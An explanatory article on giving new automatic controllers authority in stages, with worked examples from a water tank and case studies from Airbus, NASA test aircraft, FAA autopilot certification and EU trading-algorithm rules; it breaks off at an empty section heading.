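# Giving new automatic control systems authority in stages at first use

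## Why a new control system is given little authority at first

In staged introduction, engineers first run a new automatic control system in a simple mode or with a person in charge. They keep tight limits on what the system can do and loosen them as evidence builds that it behaves well. Airbus test crews, for example, have flown new airliners for the first time in a simplified control mode. Engineers use versions of the practice in chemical processing, spaceflight and driverless vehicles, and some researchers and companies now propose introducing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) the same way.

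### A heater and a tank

A controller is a device or program used to make a machine or process behave as wanted. Control engineers call the machine or process the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a reactor or a tank of water. The controller reads sensors that measure the plant and commands actuators that change it.

For example, an owner might want to keep a tank of 100 litres of water at 60 °C in a room at 20 °C. The sensor is a thermometer, and the actuator is an electric heater with a maximum output of 3 kilowatts. If the tank loses 25 watts for every degree it is warmer than the room, holding it at 60 °C takes 25 × 40 = 1,000 watts.

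The simplest controller sets the heater to 1,000 watts and leaves it there. Peet's *Lecture 1*, a set of university slides, calls this open-loop control and defines it as actuation without measurement. It works as long as the calculation matches the tank's actual conditions. If the room cools to 10 °C, the water drops to 50 °C, but the heater stays at 1,000 watts. Course slides from the University of Illinois make the same point about a car's cruise control, where an engineer who fixes the throttle in advance cannot know the number of passengers, the hills or the wind.

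A closed-loop controller uses the thermometer. A simple rule is to supply 475 watts for each degree by which the water falls short of 60 °C. The temperature T settles where the heat going in equals the heat leaking out:

475 × (60 − T) = 25 × (T − 20), which gives T = 58 °C.

With the room at 10 °C, the same calculation gives 57.5 °C, so a change that lowered the open-loop tank's temperature by ten degrees now lowers it by half a degree. The standing error of two degrees is typical of a purely proportional rule. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, adding a term that sums the error over time brings the error to zero in steady conditions.

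Feedback is this mutual influence, in which the controller's commands change the plant and the plant's new state changes the next command. FBSwiki lists instability among its drawbacks, along with noise that passes from the sensors into the plant. If the thermometer is far downstream of the heater, the controller keeps heating because of old readings, overshoots, and then waits too long before heating again. With the figures above, a lag of about 24 minutes is enough to keep the temperature swinging instead of settling. If the designer had assumed a lag of five minutes, the controller would work well in the calculations but badly on a tank with the longer lag.

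### The dimensions of authority

Authority is how much a controller may do without a person's approval. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, describe autonomy in spacecraft as a transfer of "delegated and bounded authority" from people to the machine. The bounds can be of several kinds, and for the tank they might look like this:

| Dimension | At first use | Later |
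|---|---|---|
| Which actuators | Heater only | Heater, inlet valve and drain |
| How far | Up to 1.5 kilowatts | The full 3 kilowatts |
| How fast | Output changes by at most 100 watts a minute | No limit on the rate |
| In what conditions | Tank full, room between 15 and 25 °C | Any season, any level that covers the heater |
| For how long | One hour, then back to manual | Day and night |
| With whose approval | An operator confirms each change | No confirmation; the operator reads a daily log |

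The conditions in the fourth row make up the controller's operating envelope.

Engineers can widen the limit in any row without changing the others, and a single limit can determine how bad a fault becomes. If the thermometer slips out of the water and reads the air at 20 °C, the controller computes a huge error and commands all the heat it is allowed. With a limit of 3 kilowatts, the water boils in a little over three hours, but with a limit of 1.5 kilowatts it levels off at 80 °C. The lower limit also slows normal heating, so warming a cold tank from 20 to 50 °C takes more than three hours instead of about eighty minutes.

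### Levels of automation

Writers on automation have often reduced a system's authority to a single scale. The best known has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the wording that later authors usually quote, the person does everything at level 1, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and reports to the person afterwards, always at 7, only on request at 8, and at its own discretion at 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

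Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the ladder but applied it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A tank controller, for example, might log temperatures without human help but leave every choice of heater setting to the operator. Hart (2007), in *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions*, describes a finer scheme, a NASA design tool that rates each spacecraft function at four stages (observe, orient, decide, act) on two scales. A five-point scale measures independence from the ground, and an eight-point scale measures independence from people altogether. If an astronaut docks by hand without radio contact, the docking scores high on the first scale and low on the second.

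Some engineers would drop the levels. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report to the Pentagon, calls them unproductive as a plan for development. A mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change from one moment to the next. The task force argued that managers who treat the levels as milestones add computer functions for their own sake and end up with brittle designs that need extra staff to fill the gaps. A staged plan can easily lead to the same mistake, but its stages do not have to raise the level of automation or end at level 10. An engineer can extend the tank controller's operating envelope from summer to winter, for example, and leave the operator's approval exactly as it was.

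A single number also omits most of the table above. The ten levels cover approval and reporting, so two tank controllers can both be at level 7 while only one has enough power to boil the water. The number does not measure how well tested a system is, either. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish autonomy levels, which assign roles to people and machines, from readiness levels, which rate technical maturity. For example, a fully automatic thermostat can be more mature than a program that only gives advice.

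### Why first use is the riskiest time

Before a control system is first used, its engineers are partly guessing how the plant behaves and whether the sensors work. If a thermometer reads ten degrees low, the controller will hold the water at 67.5 °C while the display shows 57.5 °C. If the thermometer is wired so that its reading falls as the water warms, the controller will add more heat as the water gets hotter. The software may also have faults in parts of the program that haven't been tested.

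*Out of control* (2003), by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined the causes of 34 control system incidents. According to a summary in the trade publication FMLink, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in only 6%. Specification errors are also harder to find in advance than installation errors, because a controller built faithfully to a bad specification will pass a test that checks it against that specification. Changes made after commissioning caused another 20% of the incidents, which suggests that a heavily modified system should be treated as cautiously as a new one. The sample is small, and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE held in 2003 that its findings still applied.

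Data on industrial plants also support limiting a new system's authority at first, though less directly. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That estimate is based on loss records from the early 1990s and covers startups of every kind, most of them with familiar controllers. CSB (2005) counted three startups of continuous equipment among 38 significant incidents, with 22 deaths. Because such equipment spends very little of its life starting up, even three in 38 suggests a higher risk during startup.

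The *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives reasons that also apply to a new controller: inexact instructions, new or modified equipment, valves in the wrong position, and operators who have little practice, have worked long hours and are under pressure to start production.

Many of the items on that list were present on 28 August 2008 at the Bayer CropScience pesticide works in Institute, West Virginia. During a long outage, Bayer had replaced the computer control system on the unit that made methomyl, a pesticide ingredient. The new screens were completely different, and operators told CSB investigators that they were used to keyboard entry and not yet comfortable with the mouse. Staff restarted the unit without first testing and calibrating the equipment. According to the CSB's final report, they discovered after the startup had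 begun that critical instruments were missing. The control board was also not properly configured for the upgraded system, according to a later CSB document. A pressure vessel exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight.

The investigators concluded that a principal cause of the accident was the deliberate overriding of an interlock, a safeguard that blocks an unsafe step. This interlock kept chemical residue out of the vessel until the vessel held clean solvent at a safe temperature. The accident was therefore not a case of runaway software, but it does show how many weaknesses can coincide when a new control system, new equipment and half-trained operators all start work on the same day. One lesson CSB drew was that new computer controls need calibration and functional tests before anyone uses them to start up a unit.

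### What staging buys, and its costs

The main reason for staging is to have the controller make its first mistakes while it can do little harm. The tank with the capped heater, for example, reached 80 °C instead of boiling. Chemical companies already do something similar during ordinary startups, when, according to CSB, operators run many automatic systems under manual control.

Staging also gives engineers information about the system. With the heater capped at 1.5 kilowatts, cold water should, by the figures above, warm by between 11 and 12 degrees in the first hour. If it warms by only eight, the engineer knows that the account of the tank is wrong and can correct it before raising the cap. Some of this information can only be gathered in use. Hobbs and colleagues point out that nobody can fully reproduce the conditions of space on Earth, so part of the testing of a spacecraft controller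 has to take place in service.

Operators also learn during the early stages. According to research that Hobbs and colleagues review, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust in it when it errs. One pilot in a study expected that pilots would switch a system off after a single mistake. Hart records that ground staff and crews on early NASA spacecraft sometimes disabled automated functions because they did not trust them. In advisory mode, the controller recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. An error in this mode probably damages trust less than the same error at full authority, and it shows operators where the controller is weak.

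Delay is the most obvious drawback of giving authority in stages. It is only a nuisance with the slow-heating tank, but an idle chemical unit loses money every day. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* reports that investigators concluded Bayer restarted the unit prematurely, under pressure to resume production. A long staged plan adds to that pressure, and people may respond by skipping stages. A system can also get stuck partway through the stages. Hart writes that much of the automation on the International Space Station proved so difficult and expensive to modify that many functions ended up disabled or bypassed.

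Each added stage brings another change of mode, which can itself go wrong. When an operator takes over a robot arm from a computer, the hand control and the arm may be in different positions, and the arm can jerk unless the software reconciles them first. Similarly, if the controller's term that adds up past error keeps running while a person works the tank's heater by hand, the controller may turn the heater to full as soon as it regains control.

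The evidence from the early stages is also limited, because engineers sensibly choose easy conditions for them and the record covers only those conditions. The Defense Science Board raised this problem with military drones, since most experience with them had come from places where no enemy challenged American control of the air. A hundred uneventful hours in a warm room are little evidence about the tank in January, and how much they can prove even about warm rooms is a statistical question.

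Staging also depends on human supervisors, who get tired. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

On balance the practice pays where a mistake could be serious and partial authority is possible. It would be wasted on a cheap aquarium heater. Some tasks, on the other hand, do not divide. A spacecraft landing on a distant planet is too far away for anyone on Earth to approve its commands in time, so the onboard controller has to perform the whole landing at its first attempt, and the engineers must get their evidence beforehand. Where staging is possible, the work runs roughly in this order:

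1. Choose a fallback mode, the simpler and already trusted way of running the plant.
2. Set limits on what the new controller can do.
3. Arrange for control to return to the fallback mode automatically when a limit is near.
4. Test the controller, the limits and the takeover in simulation.
5. Run the controller on live data without giving it control.
6. Close the loop for the first time, in easy conditions and in small steps.
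7. Decide from the results whether to widen the controller's authority, hold it or withdraw it.

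## Choosing the simpler mode to fall back on

For the water tank, the fallback might be an operator who reads a second thermometer and sets the heater's power with a dial. Engineers choose the fallback first because it restricts everything that follows. A new controller is unsafe in conditions where the fallback could not take over.

### What makes a fallback good

A fallback should be simpler than the new controller, since each added function can contain a fault and needs testing. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes airliners with two kinds of flight control computer. The secondary computers lack some of the automatic limits and comfort features of the primary ones, and the engineers consider them more robust for that reason. A simpler mode usually performs somewhat worse. An operator adjusting a dial will let the tank's temperature vary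 more than a feedback controller would, but that is tolerable for a few hours.

The fallback also needs a record of use in the conditions where it may have to take over. If engineers write a backup alongside the new controller and never run it, the backup is as untested as the new controller.

Independence is harder to achieve. If the operator at the dial reads the same faulty thermometer as the controller, both will overheat the water. Airbus gives its primary and secondary computers different processors, software and specifications, and Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which this helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both primary computers shut down in the heat, because a batch of them contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure in a single component disabled all three primary computers until the crew reset them. Independence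 can also erode unintentionally. As the number of chip suppliers shrinks, two design teams working separately may well buy the same part, so Airbus now has its teams agree to buy different ones.

An operator should be able to reach the fallback at any moment with a single action. Embraer's fly-by-wire business jets have a guarded switch for this, according to *A fly-by-wire future?*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA. The plant must also still be in a state the fallback can manage. Once a new controller has drained the tank below the heater, for example, it is too late to switch to manual control of the heater. The simplest fallback is to switch everything off, which works for the tank, since it just cools, but not for an aircraft in flight or a chemical reactor whose contents go on producing heat after the feed stops.

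The people who will use the fallback need practice with it, but they get less practice in ordinary work as the new controller becomes more reliable.

### Airbus flight control laws

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A control law is the rule that turns the stick's position and the sensor readings into surface movements. Airbus airliners have several control laws, and the computers switch to progressively simpler ones as equipment fails.

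In normal law, the stick sets how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over, whatever its speed. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft holds its path, and the computers adjust the trim, a steady tail setting that saves the pilot from holding the stick against a constant force. The computers also enforce limits, called protections, however far the pilot moves the stick. The nose stays between 30° above the horizon and 15° below it, the bank stops at 67°, and the wing does not stall (lose lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle).

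SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, a page on an aviation safety website, describes the steps for the A330. In outline they are:

| Law | Typical causes | What the aircraft loses | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Nothing | Steer |
| Alternate 1 | Fault in one elevator or one air-data unit | Pitch limits and automatic stall protection | Watch the speed; recover from a stall by hand |
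| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data or two inertial units; both engines out | The bank limit as well; the stick now moves the roll surfaces directly | Watch the bank angle too |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary computers or all three inertial units | All remaining protections, automatic trim and the autopilot | Trim by hand and stay within every limit unaided |
| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | All electronic control | Hold the aircraft level with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while the computers restart |

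The order of the laws follows from the measurements each one requires. Computers need reliable readings of speed and angle to keep an aircraft from stalling. According to Traverse and colleagues, the full limits apply when all three units that measure air data and motion are working. With one unit left, warnings replace the limits. With none left, the aircraft is in direct law, which sets its gains (how far a surface moves for a given stick movement) from the position of the flaps and slats on the wing. In direct law, the aircraft handles much like an older airliner. Airbus test crews have used this law for first flights.

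Each step down to a simpler mode leaves the pilot with more to do. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft dropped into alternate law, a control mode in which it can stall. According to AOPA, the crew did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and they lost control while flying by hand. The fallback mode was flyable, but the crew had to rely on their own skills when their instruments were least reliable.

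### Manual, automatic, cascade and supervisory control

Industrial control loops have a similar ladder. Suppose steam now heats the tank through a coil. In manual mode, the operator sets the steam valve directly, for example to 42% open. In automatic mode, the operator enters the desired temperature, called the setpoint, and a controller moves the valve.

In cascade mode, one controller supplies the setpoint of another. In a steam-heated water tank, for example, the temperature controller calculates how much steam the tank needs, and a flow controller adjusts the valve to supply that amount. If the steam pressure drops, the flow controller corrects for it before the water cools. In supervisory control, a computer sets the setpoints of many loops at once. It might run the tank a little cooler while steam is expensive.

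To fall back, the operator removes these layers from the top:

1. If the supervisory computer misbehaves, the operator disconnects it. The loops below hold their last setpoints until the operator enters new ones.
2. If the temperature controller or its thermometer fails, the operator breaks the cascade and enters a steam flow by hand. The flow controller goes on holding that flow.
3. If the flow meter fails too, the operator switches the flow loop to manual and moves the valve, using whatever instruments still work.

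As in an Airbus, each step down to a simpler mode in an industrial plant needs fewer working sensors and gives a person more to do. The first step is less disruptive than in an Airbus, because every control loop keeps running when the supervisory computer fails, and nobody has to touch a valve. Manual mode, the last step, uses the same valve as all the other modes, so if that valve sticks open, the operator needs a second valve further up the pipe.

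### Switching without a jolt

Switching modes can jolt the plant if the new mode's first output differs from the old mode's last output. Engineers call a switch that avoids this jolt a bumpless transfer.

The common industrial controller is proportional-integral, with the output

u = Kp·e + I

Here u is the output as a percentage of full power, e is the error (the setpoint minus the measurement, as a percentage of the sensor's range), Kp is the gain, and I is the integral term, the running total of past error. The first part of the formula depends only on the present error. While an operator is working the heater by hand, the controller's output is not driving the plant, so the error accumulated during that time is meaningless and the designer is free to choose I at the moment of the switch.

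The output just after the switch should equal the operator's last setting, u_manual:

Kp·e + I = u_manual, which gives I = u_manual − Kp·e.

Take the tank with its 3-kilowatt electric heater again. The operator has the heater at 42%, the setpoint is 60 °C and the water is at 57 °C. With a thermometer that covers 0 to 100 °C, the error is 3%. If Kp is 2, then

I = 42 − 2 × 3 = 36%,

and the controller starts at 6 + 36 = 42%, exactly where the operator left off. If the integral started at zero instead, the output would drop to 6%. The heater would go from 1,260 watts to 180, while the tank loses 925 watts at that temperature, so water that had been warming would begin to cool. The integral would repair this in time, but slowly. If it grew by 0.6 percentage points a minute at that error, it would need an hour to climb back to 36%.

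The software usually recalculates I throughout manual operation, so the operator can switch to automatic at any moment. When the operator switches back to manual, the manual setting starts from the controller's last output. Many controllers also make the setpoint follow the measured temperature in manual mode. The error is then zero at the switch to automatic, I equals u_manual, and the tank stays at 57 °C until the operator raises the setpoint.

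The formula only matches the outputs at one instant. With a faulty thermometer, the controller would start smoothly but still take the tank to the wrong temperature. A smooth switch can also go unnoticed. *Flying Beyond the Stall*, a NASA book on the experimental X-31 jet, describes trials of a control mode that disengaged by itself at low throttle. The aircraft flew so similarly afterwards that pilots first learned of the change when the control room called them. A good switch is therefore smooth for the plant and alerts the operator with a light or a tone.

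### The F-8 and its analogue backup

Engineers on NASA's F-8 project designed a fallback and the switch to it together (NASA, 1975). They removed every mechanical link between the fighter's cockpit controls and its control surfaces, and installed a guidance computer from the Apollo Moon programme. On 25 May 1972 the F-8 became the first aircraft to fly with a digital fly-by-wire system as its main means of control.

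The F-8 had only one Apollo computer, so the backup had to be able to bring the aircraft home alone. The engineers chose an analogue system with three parallel channels. Its circuits worked on continuous voltages and ran no software, so an error in the Apollo software could not recur in it. The backup moved the control surfaces in proportion to the stick and pedals, without feedback from the aircraft's motion. This was enough because a pilot can fly an F-8 through most of its flight envelope without artificial stabilisation. The backup also had its own stick sensors and batteries that could run it for at least an hour, but it shared the hydraulic actuators with the primary system.

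The pilot could switch to the backup with a paddle on the stick, and some faults triggered the switch automatically. While the digital system was flying, integrators in the backup kept adjusting its output to match, which applied the bumpless rule in hardware. In about 40 switches during flight, the surfaces always moved by less than 1°. The match was poorer in abrupt manoeuvres. In simulator tests, a switch in the middle of a stick movement could leave the aircraft badly out of trim, which the pilot would then have to correct.

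The pilot could select the backup at any time, but returning to the digital system was deliberately harder. A comparator blocked the return if the two systems' commands differed by more than 3° for the elevator or rudder, or 4° for the ailerons.

The digital system never failed in flight, but pilots flew about 14 of the programme's 58 hours on the backup, which exposed weaknesses in the backup. It was so sensitive in roll during formation flying that one pilot rated it 6 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. The engineers then made it ignore small sideways movements of the stick. But pilots preferred the backup for aiming a gunsight in a tightening turn because its pitch response was smoother.

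Keeping the two systems independent made it harder to switch between them smoothly. They counted brief presses of the trim button differently, so their trim settings drifted apart during long periods on the backup. More wiring between them would have fixed this but also created new ways for a fault in one to affect the other. The engineers kept the systems separate, changed the pilots' procedure and monitored the settings from the ground.

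### When no person can take over

The F-8's backup could leave stability to the pilot. Some aircraft are unstable, meaning that a small deviation grows by itself, as when someone balances a broom on a fingertip. Designers accept instability because it can avoid the drag that a conventional aircraft's tail adds by pushing down to balance the wing.

If an aircraft's deviation in pitch doubles every fifth of a second, a pilot who takes 0.6 seconds to notice and respond faces a deviation eight times its original size, and the late correction may well increase it further. A computer that acts 40 times a second responds after 0.025 seconds, when the deviation has grown by about 9%. Because an unaided pilot would respond too slowly to control such an aircraft, the fallback must itself be an automatic controller.

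The F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, is mildly unstable at subsonic speeds. Its early versions used four parallel analogue flight-control channels with no mechanical backup. If one channel breaks, the others carry on, but this offers little protection against a design error that all four share.

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was much less stable. According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), the aircraft's control system adjusted the surfaces with up to 40 commands a second. It had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two took over, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to analogue control. The analogue mode could keep working if one of its three computers failed.

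Because this backup also had to stabilise the aircraft, it was hard to keep simple. The force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so at twice the speed one degree of movement has four times the effect. A gain that suits one speed is too weak at lower speeds and too strong at higher ones. The designers had hoped to give the analogue backup one constant set of gains, but simulation showed that they could not (Sefic and Maxwell, 1986, *X-29A Technology Demonstrator Flight Test Program Overview*). To avoid delaying the programme during the redesign, the team began flying in December 1984 with constant gains in the backup, which restricted the whole aircraft to a limited flight envelope. They installed the full-envelope system in autumn 1985.

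### The loss of the X-31

The X-31 was another unstable research aircraft, built by the United States and Germany to test extreme manoeuvres. Its computers set their gains from speed, altitude and the angle at which the aircraft met the air. *Breaking the mishap chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012), a NASA book of accident studies, describes its three fallback modes. One, R3, was for air-data failures. The pilot selected it with a button, and it used fixed gains that kept the aircraft stable over a wide range of speeds, including landing. Air-data computers failed several times early in the programme, and each time the pilot landed uneventfully in R3.

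On 19 January 1995 the German test pilot Karl-Heinz Lang was finishing a flight over the Californian desert. Engineers had replaced the aircraft's heated airspeed probe with an unheated one that measured better at steep angles but iced up more easily. Lang noticed moisture in the air and turned on the probe's heating switch, which no longer did anything. Later his display showed 207 knots, an impossible speed at his angle and power setting. He suspected ice but assumed the heater was dealing with it.

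Ice in the probe was making the measured airspeed too low, so the computers set their gains too high. If the true speed is 1.4 times the measured one, each degree of surface movement has about twice the effect that the control law allows for. The aircraft began to pitch up and down in growing swings until the nose went past vertical. Lang ejected but seriously injured his back, and the X-31 crashed.

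R3 did not use airspeed, so the ice would not have affected it. Merlin and colleagues conclude that Lang could have saved the aircraft by pushing that one button before he lost control. John Bosworth, the project's chief engineer at the NASA centre, said much the same when staff looked back on the accident, Levine reports in the centre's newspaper (*X-31's loss*).

Lang got no alarm until the last moment. The system detected bad air data by comparing two air-data computers, but both took their pressure from the same probe, so both gave the same wrong speed. The safety analyses had missed this. A 1989 analysis listed a blocked probe as a hazard and recorded that the system would switch to a fallback mode, although only the pilot could make that switch. In simulations before the first flight, loss of the probe's pressure had led to loss of the aircraft. The engineers judged that only something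 like a bird strike could cause the pressure loss and that the pilot would have time to select R3, and they never filed a problem report.

The notice that the new probe had no heater was lost before publication, and four of the five active pilots believed the heating still worked. An engineer in the control room knew it did not and told the test conductor, who told Lang only when they reached the landing checklist, seconds before the warning tone sounded.

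R3 was simple, proven and within reach, and it did not depend on the faulty sensor. The crew did not use it because they had no procedure for air data that went bad gradually, and so no rule for pressing the button when the airspeed made no sense. Switching to it automatically would have required a second source of airspeed to detect the error. Ken Szalai, a former director of the centre, told staff that a team is unlikely to sort out such a problem in a few seconds unless it has practised failures in the control room.

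## Limiting what the new controller can do

Switching to the fallback takes time because someone has to notice the fault, work out what to do and press the right button. Until then, the new controller keeps giving commands. Engineers limit those commands so that the fallback can still recover the plant when it takes over.

### Kinds of limit

A cap on the size of a command works whatever the cause of the fault. The 1.5-kilowatt cap on the tank's heater protects against both a loose thermometer and a programming error, and the engineer does not have to foresee either. The owner can also build the cap into the equipment by fitting a smaller heater, so that no software fault can exceed it. NASA engineers put limits on experimental control software in an F-18 fighter, and industrial plants restrict the settings that a new program may choose.

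A cap on how fast the controller can change its output gives people time to catch a fault. If the heater's output can rise by only 100 watts a minute, a faulty controller needs 20 minutes to go from 1,000 watts to the full 3,000, and an operator who checks every ten minutes will catch it on the way. If nobody checks, the heater still reaches full power. Slow faults are also harder to notice. In its guidance on autopilots, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes a hard-over, which drives a control to the end of its travel very quickly, from a slowover, which moves it gradually away from the correct value and which the crew may recognise late. A tight rate cap turns a hard-over into a slowover, so it works best with an alarm.

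Giving the controller fewer actuators removes whole classes of failure. If each actuator can work correctly or stick at either extreme, one actuator can go wrong in two ways and three can go wrong in 26. If the new controller runs a tank's heater and an operator keeps the drain valve, no software error can empty the tank around a hot heater. However, the controller may be unable to correct its own mistakes. For example, it cannot cool water it has overheated if it controls only the heater.

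A smaller operating envelope keeps the plant in conditions that engineers understand well and where mistakes do less damage. This works only if the controller measures those conditions correctly. On the X-31, an automatic speed limit that relied on its iced airspeed probe would have let the aircraft fly too fast.

Engineers can limit the controller to times and places where help is available. The tank's owner might run the new controller only on weekday mornings, when an experienced operator is in the building. A clock is also less likely than most sensors to give a wrong reading. But each permitted period ends with a switch back to manual control, and running the controller only in the morning produces no record of how it performs at night.

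Caps on spending or volume suit controllers that buy, sell or use up material. A cap of 200 litres a day on a tank's inlet valve limits a flood even if each opening of the valve is brief and looks normal. But a cap can stop a job halfway. If a trading program buys one share and reaches its cap before selling the share meant to offset it, the owner is left with a risk that the second trade would have cancelled.

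### Calculating how tight a limit must be

To set limits, engineers assume that the controller gives the worst command those limits allow, and that the command continues until a person or another system takes over. They then check that the plant would survive.

The figures in this example are illustrative. An aircraft flies level at 1 g, which means that its wings carry exactly its weight, and its structure is good for 2.5 g. Each degree of elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, adds 0.2 g. The new controller can move the elevator by at most 2 degrees per second, and the pilot needs 2 seconds to take over. In a hard-over, the elevator moves

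2 × 2 = 4 degrees, which adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 g.

The total is 1.8 g, which is safe. Now the same aircraft flies 1.5 times as fast. The effect of each degree rises with the square of the speed, to 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.45 g. The same failure adds

4 × 0.45 = 1.8 g,

and the total of 2.8 g breaks the limit. The controller, its rate cap and the pilot are the same as before, and only the speed is different. Engineers therefore have to choose authority and operating envelope together.

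At the higher speed there is room for only 1.5 g more, or about 3.3 degrees of elevator. The engineers could lower the rate cap to 1.6 degrees per second, stop the elevator at 3 degrees, or install a device that takes over within 1.6 seconds. They could also leave the controller unchanged and keep the aircraft below 1.35 times its original speed during the first flights. Lowering the rate cap or stopping the elevator at 3 degrees would also weaken the controller at low speed, where each degree of elevator has less effect. A cap that varies with speed avoids this but makes the protection depend on the airspeed sensor.

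The takeover time is the least certain number in the calculation. If the pilot needs 4 seconds at the original speed, the elevator moves 8 degrees and the load reaches 2.6 g, so the rate cap alone no longer protects the aircraft. Also capping the elevator's travel at 5 degrees would hold the load at 2 g however slow the pilot was, although the aircraft would still be leaving its flight path. The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that the load follows the elevator instantly. A real design needs simulation and flight tests.

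### How the FAA tests autopilot failures

US airworthiness law makes this calculation a requirement. Under the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, an airliner's autopilot must not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it hazardously off its path, even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot begins to correct the fault within a reasonable time. The 2014 guidance, still in force as amended, explains what counts as reasonable. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) adds the test procedures.

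The test crew feeds a false signal into the system, for example one that drives a control surface to its stop. They do this at the most critical weight, balance, speed and power. The test pilot lets the fault run up to the recognition point, the moment when an ordinary airline pilot flying in cloud would realise that something needed doing. The aircraft's motion or a reliable alarm can mark that moment, but movement of the control column alone does not count. For a hard-over, the FAA does not normally accept a recognition time of less than one second. The test pilot then waits again before acting, for a time that depends on how closely a crew would be watching:

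| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | 1 second |
| Takeoff, from shortly after lift-off until the flaps are in | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, below about 80 feet | None |
| Pilot steering by hand through the autopilot | None |

A hard-over in cruise therefore normally runs for at least 4 seconds. In climb, cruise and descent, the FAA wants the load to stay between 0 and 2 g throughout the failure and the recovery, and it also limits the speed. A manufacturer may go above 2 g, up to the design limit, if analysis and flight measurements show that no part of the structure is overloaded. With only its rate cap, the aircraft in the example would reach 2.6 g, outside the 0 to 2 g range. To stay within it, the aircraft would need a cap on elevator travel of 5 degrees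 at the lower speed and about 2.2 degrees at the higher speed.

Manufacturers have to show a satisfactory response to hard-overs over the whole certified range of speeds and altitudes. They can use simulation for combinations of weight and balance that the test aircraft cannot reach. They also have to allow for variation between individual autopilots, so test crews set the system to the strong end of its tolerances to check that it cannot cause dangerous loads, and to the weak end to check that it can still control the aircraft.

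The results of failure tests can also determine how low pilots may use the autopilot. Some autopilots have no built-in protection against their own failures. On an approach without vertical guidance, pilots typically may not use one of these below 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost in the worst test failure, whichever is greater. If the aircraft drops 70 feet before the test pilot recovers, airline pilots have to disconnect the autopilot by 140 feet.

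The delays of three seconds and one second go back at least to the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968). The FAA considered them reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. That reasoning seems fair for a sudden lurch but less convincing for slow faults, which may take far longer to recognize than the delay that follows. According to the 2014 guidance, a gradual roll in cruise can go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank alarm.

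### Preset limits in European trading law

For one kind of software, European law requires limits at first use. A trading algorithm is a program that decides, for example, when to place an order on a financial market, at what price and for how much. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has the title "Controlled deployment of algorithms". Before an investment firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on:

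- the number of financial instruments, such as shares or bonds, that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it builds up, meaning how much the strategy holds or owes
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders.

Most of the limits used on machines have a counterpart in algorithmic trading. Limiting the value of an order is like limiting the size of a command, and limiting the venues and instruments is like setting an operating envelope. In explaining the rule, the European Commission (2016) says firms should set "cautious" limits and monitor the algorithm more intensively to make sure it performs as expected in the live market.

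Other articles of the regulation require the firm to test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems and to have someone designated by senior management authorise its deployment. The firm must also be able to switch the algorithm off if necessary in a stressed market. Britain kept these rules in its own law after leaving the EU.

Article 8 gives no figures and does not say when a firm may raise its limits, so a firm could technically comply with limits too high to ever stop anything. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, found a similar weakness in the permanent checks that firms must run on every order. It reviewed these checks with the national regulators after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built them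 into their trading, but practice varied and was not always robust.

The briefing is not binding, but it describes in detail how a good limit works. A hard block stops any order beyond a set price, value or volume. Traders cannot override it on their own, and changing it requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may proceed by actively confirming the order. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert the monitoring staff, since a controller that keeps approaching its limits may be faulty even if it never crosses them.

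### When limits are too tight

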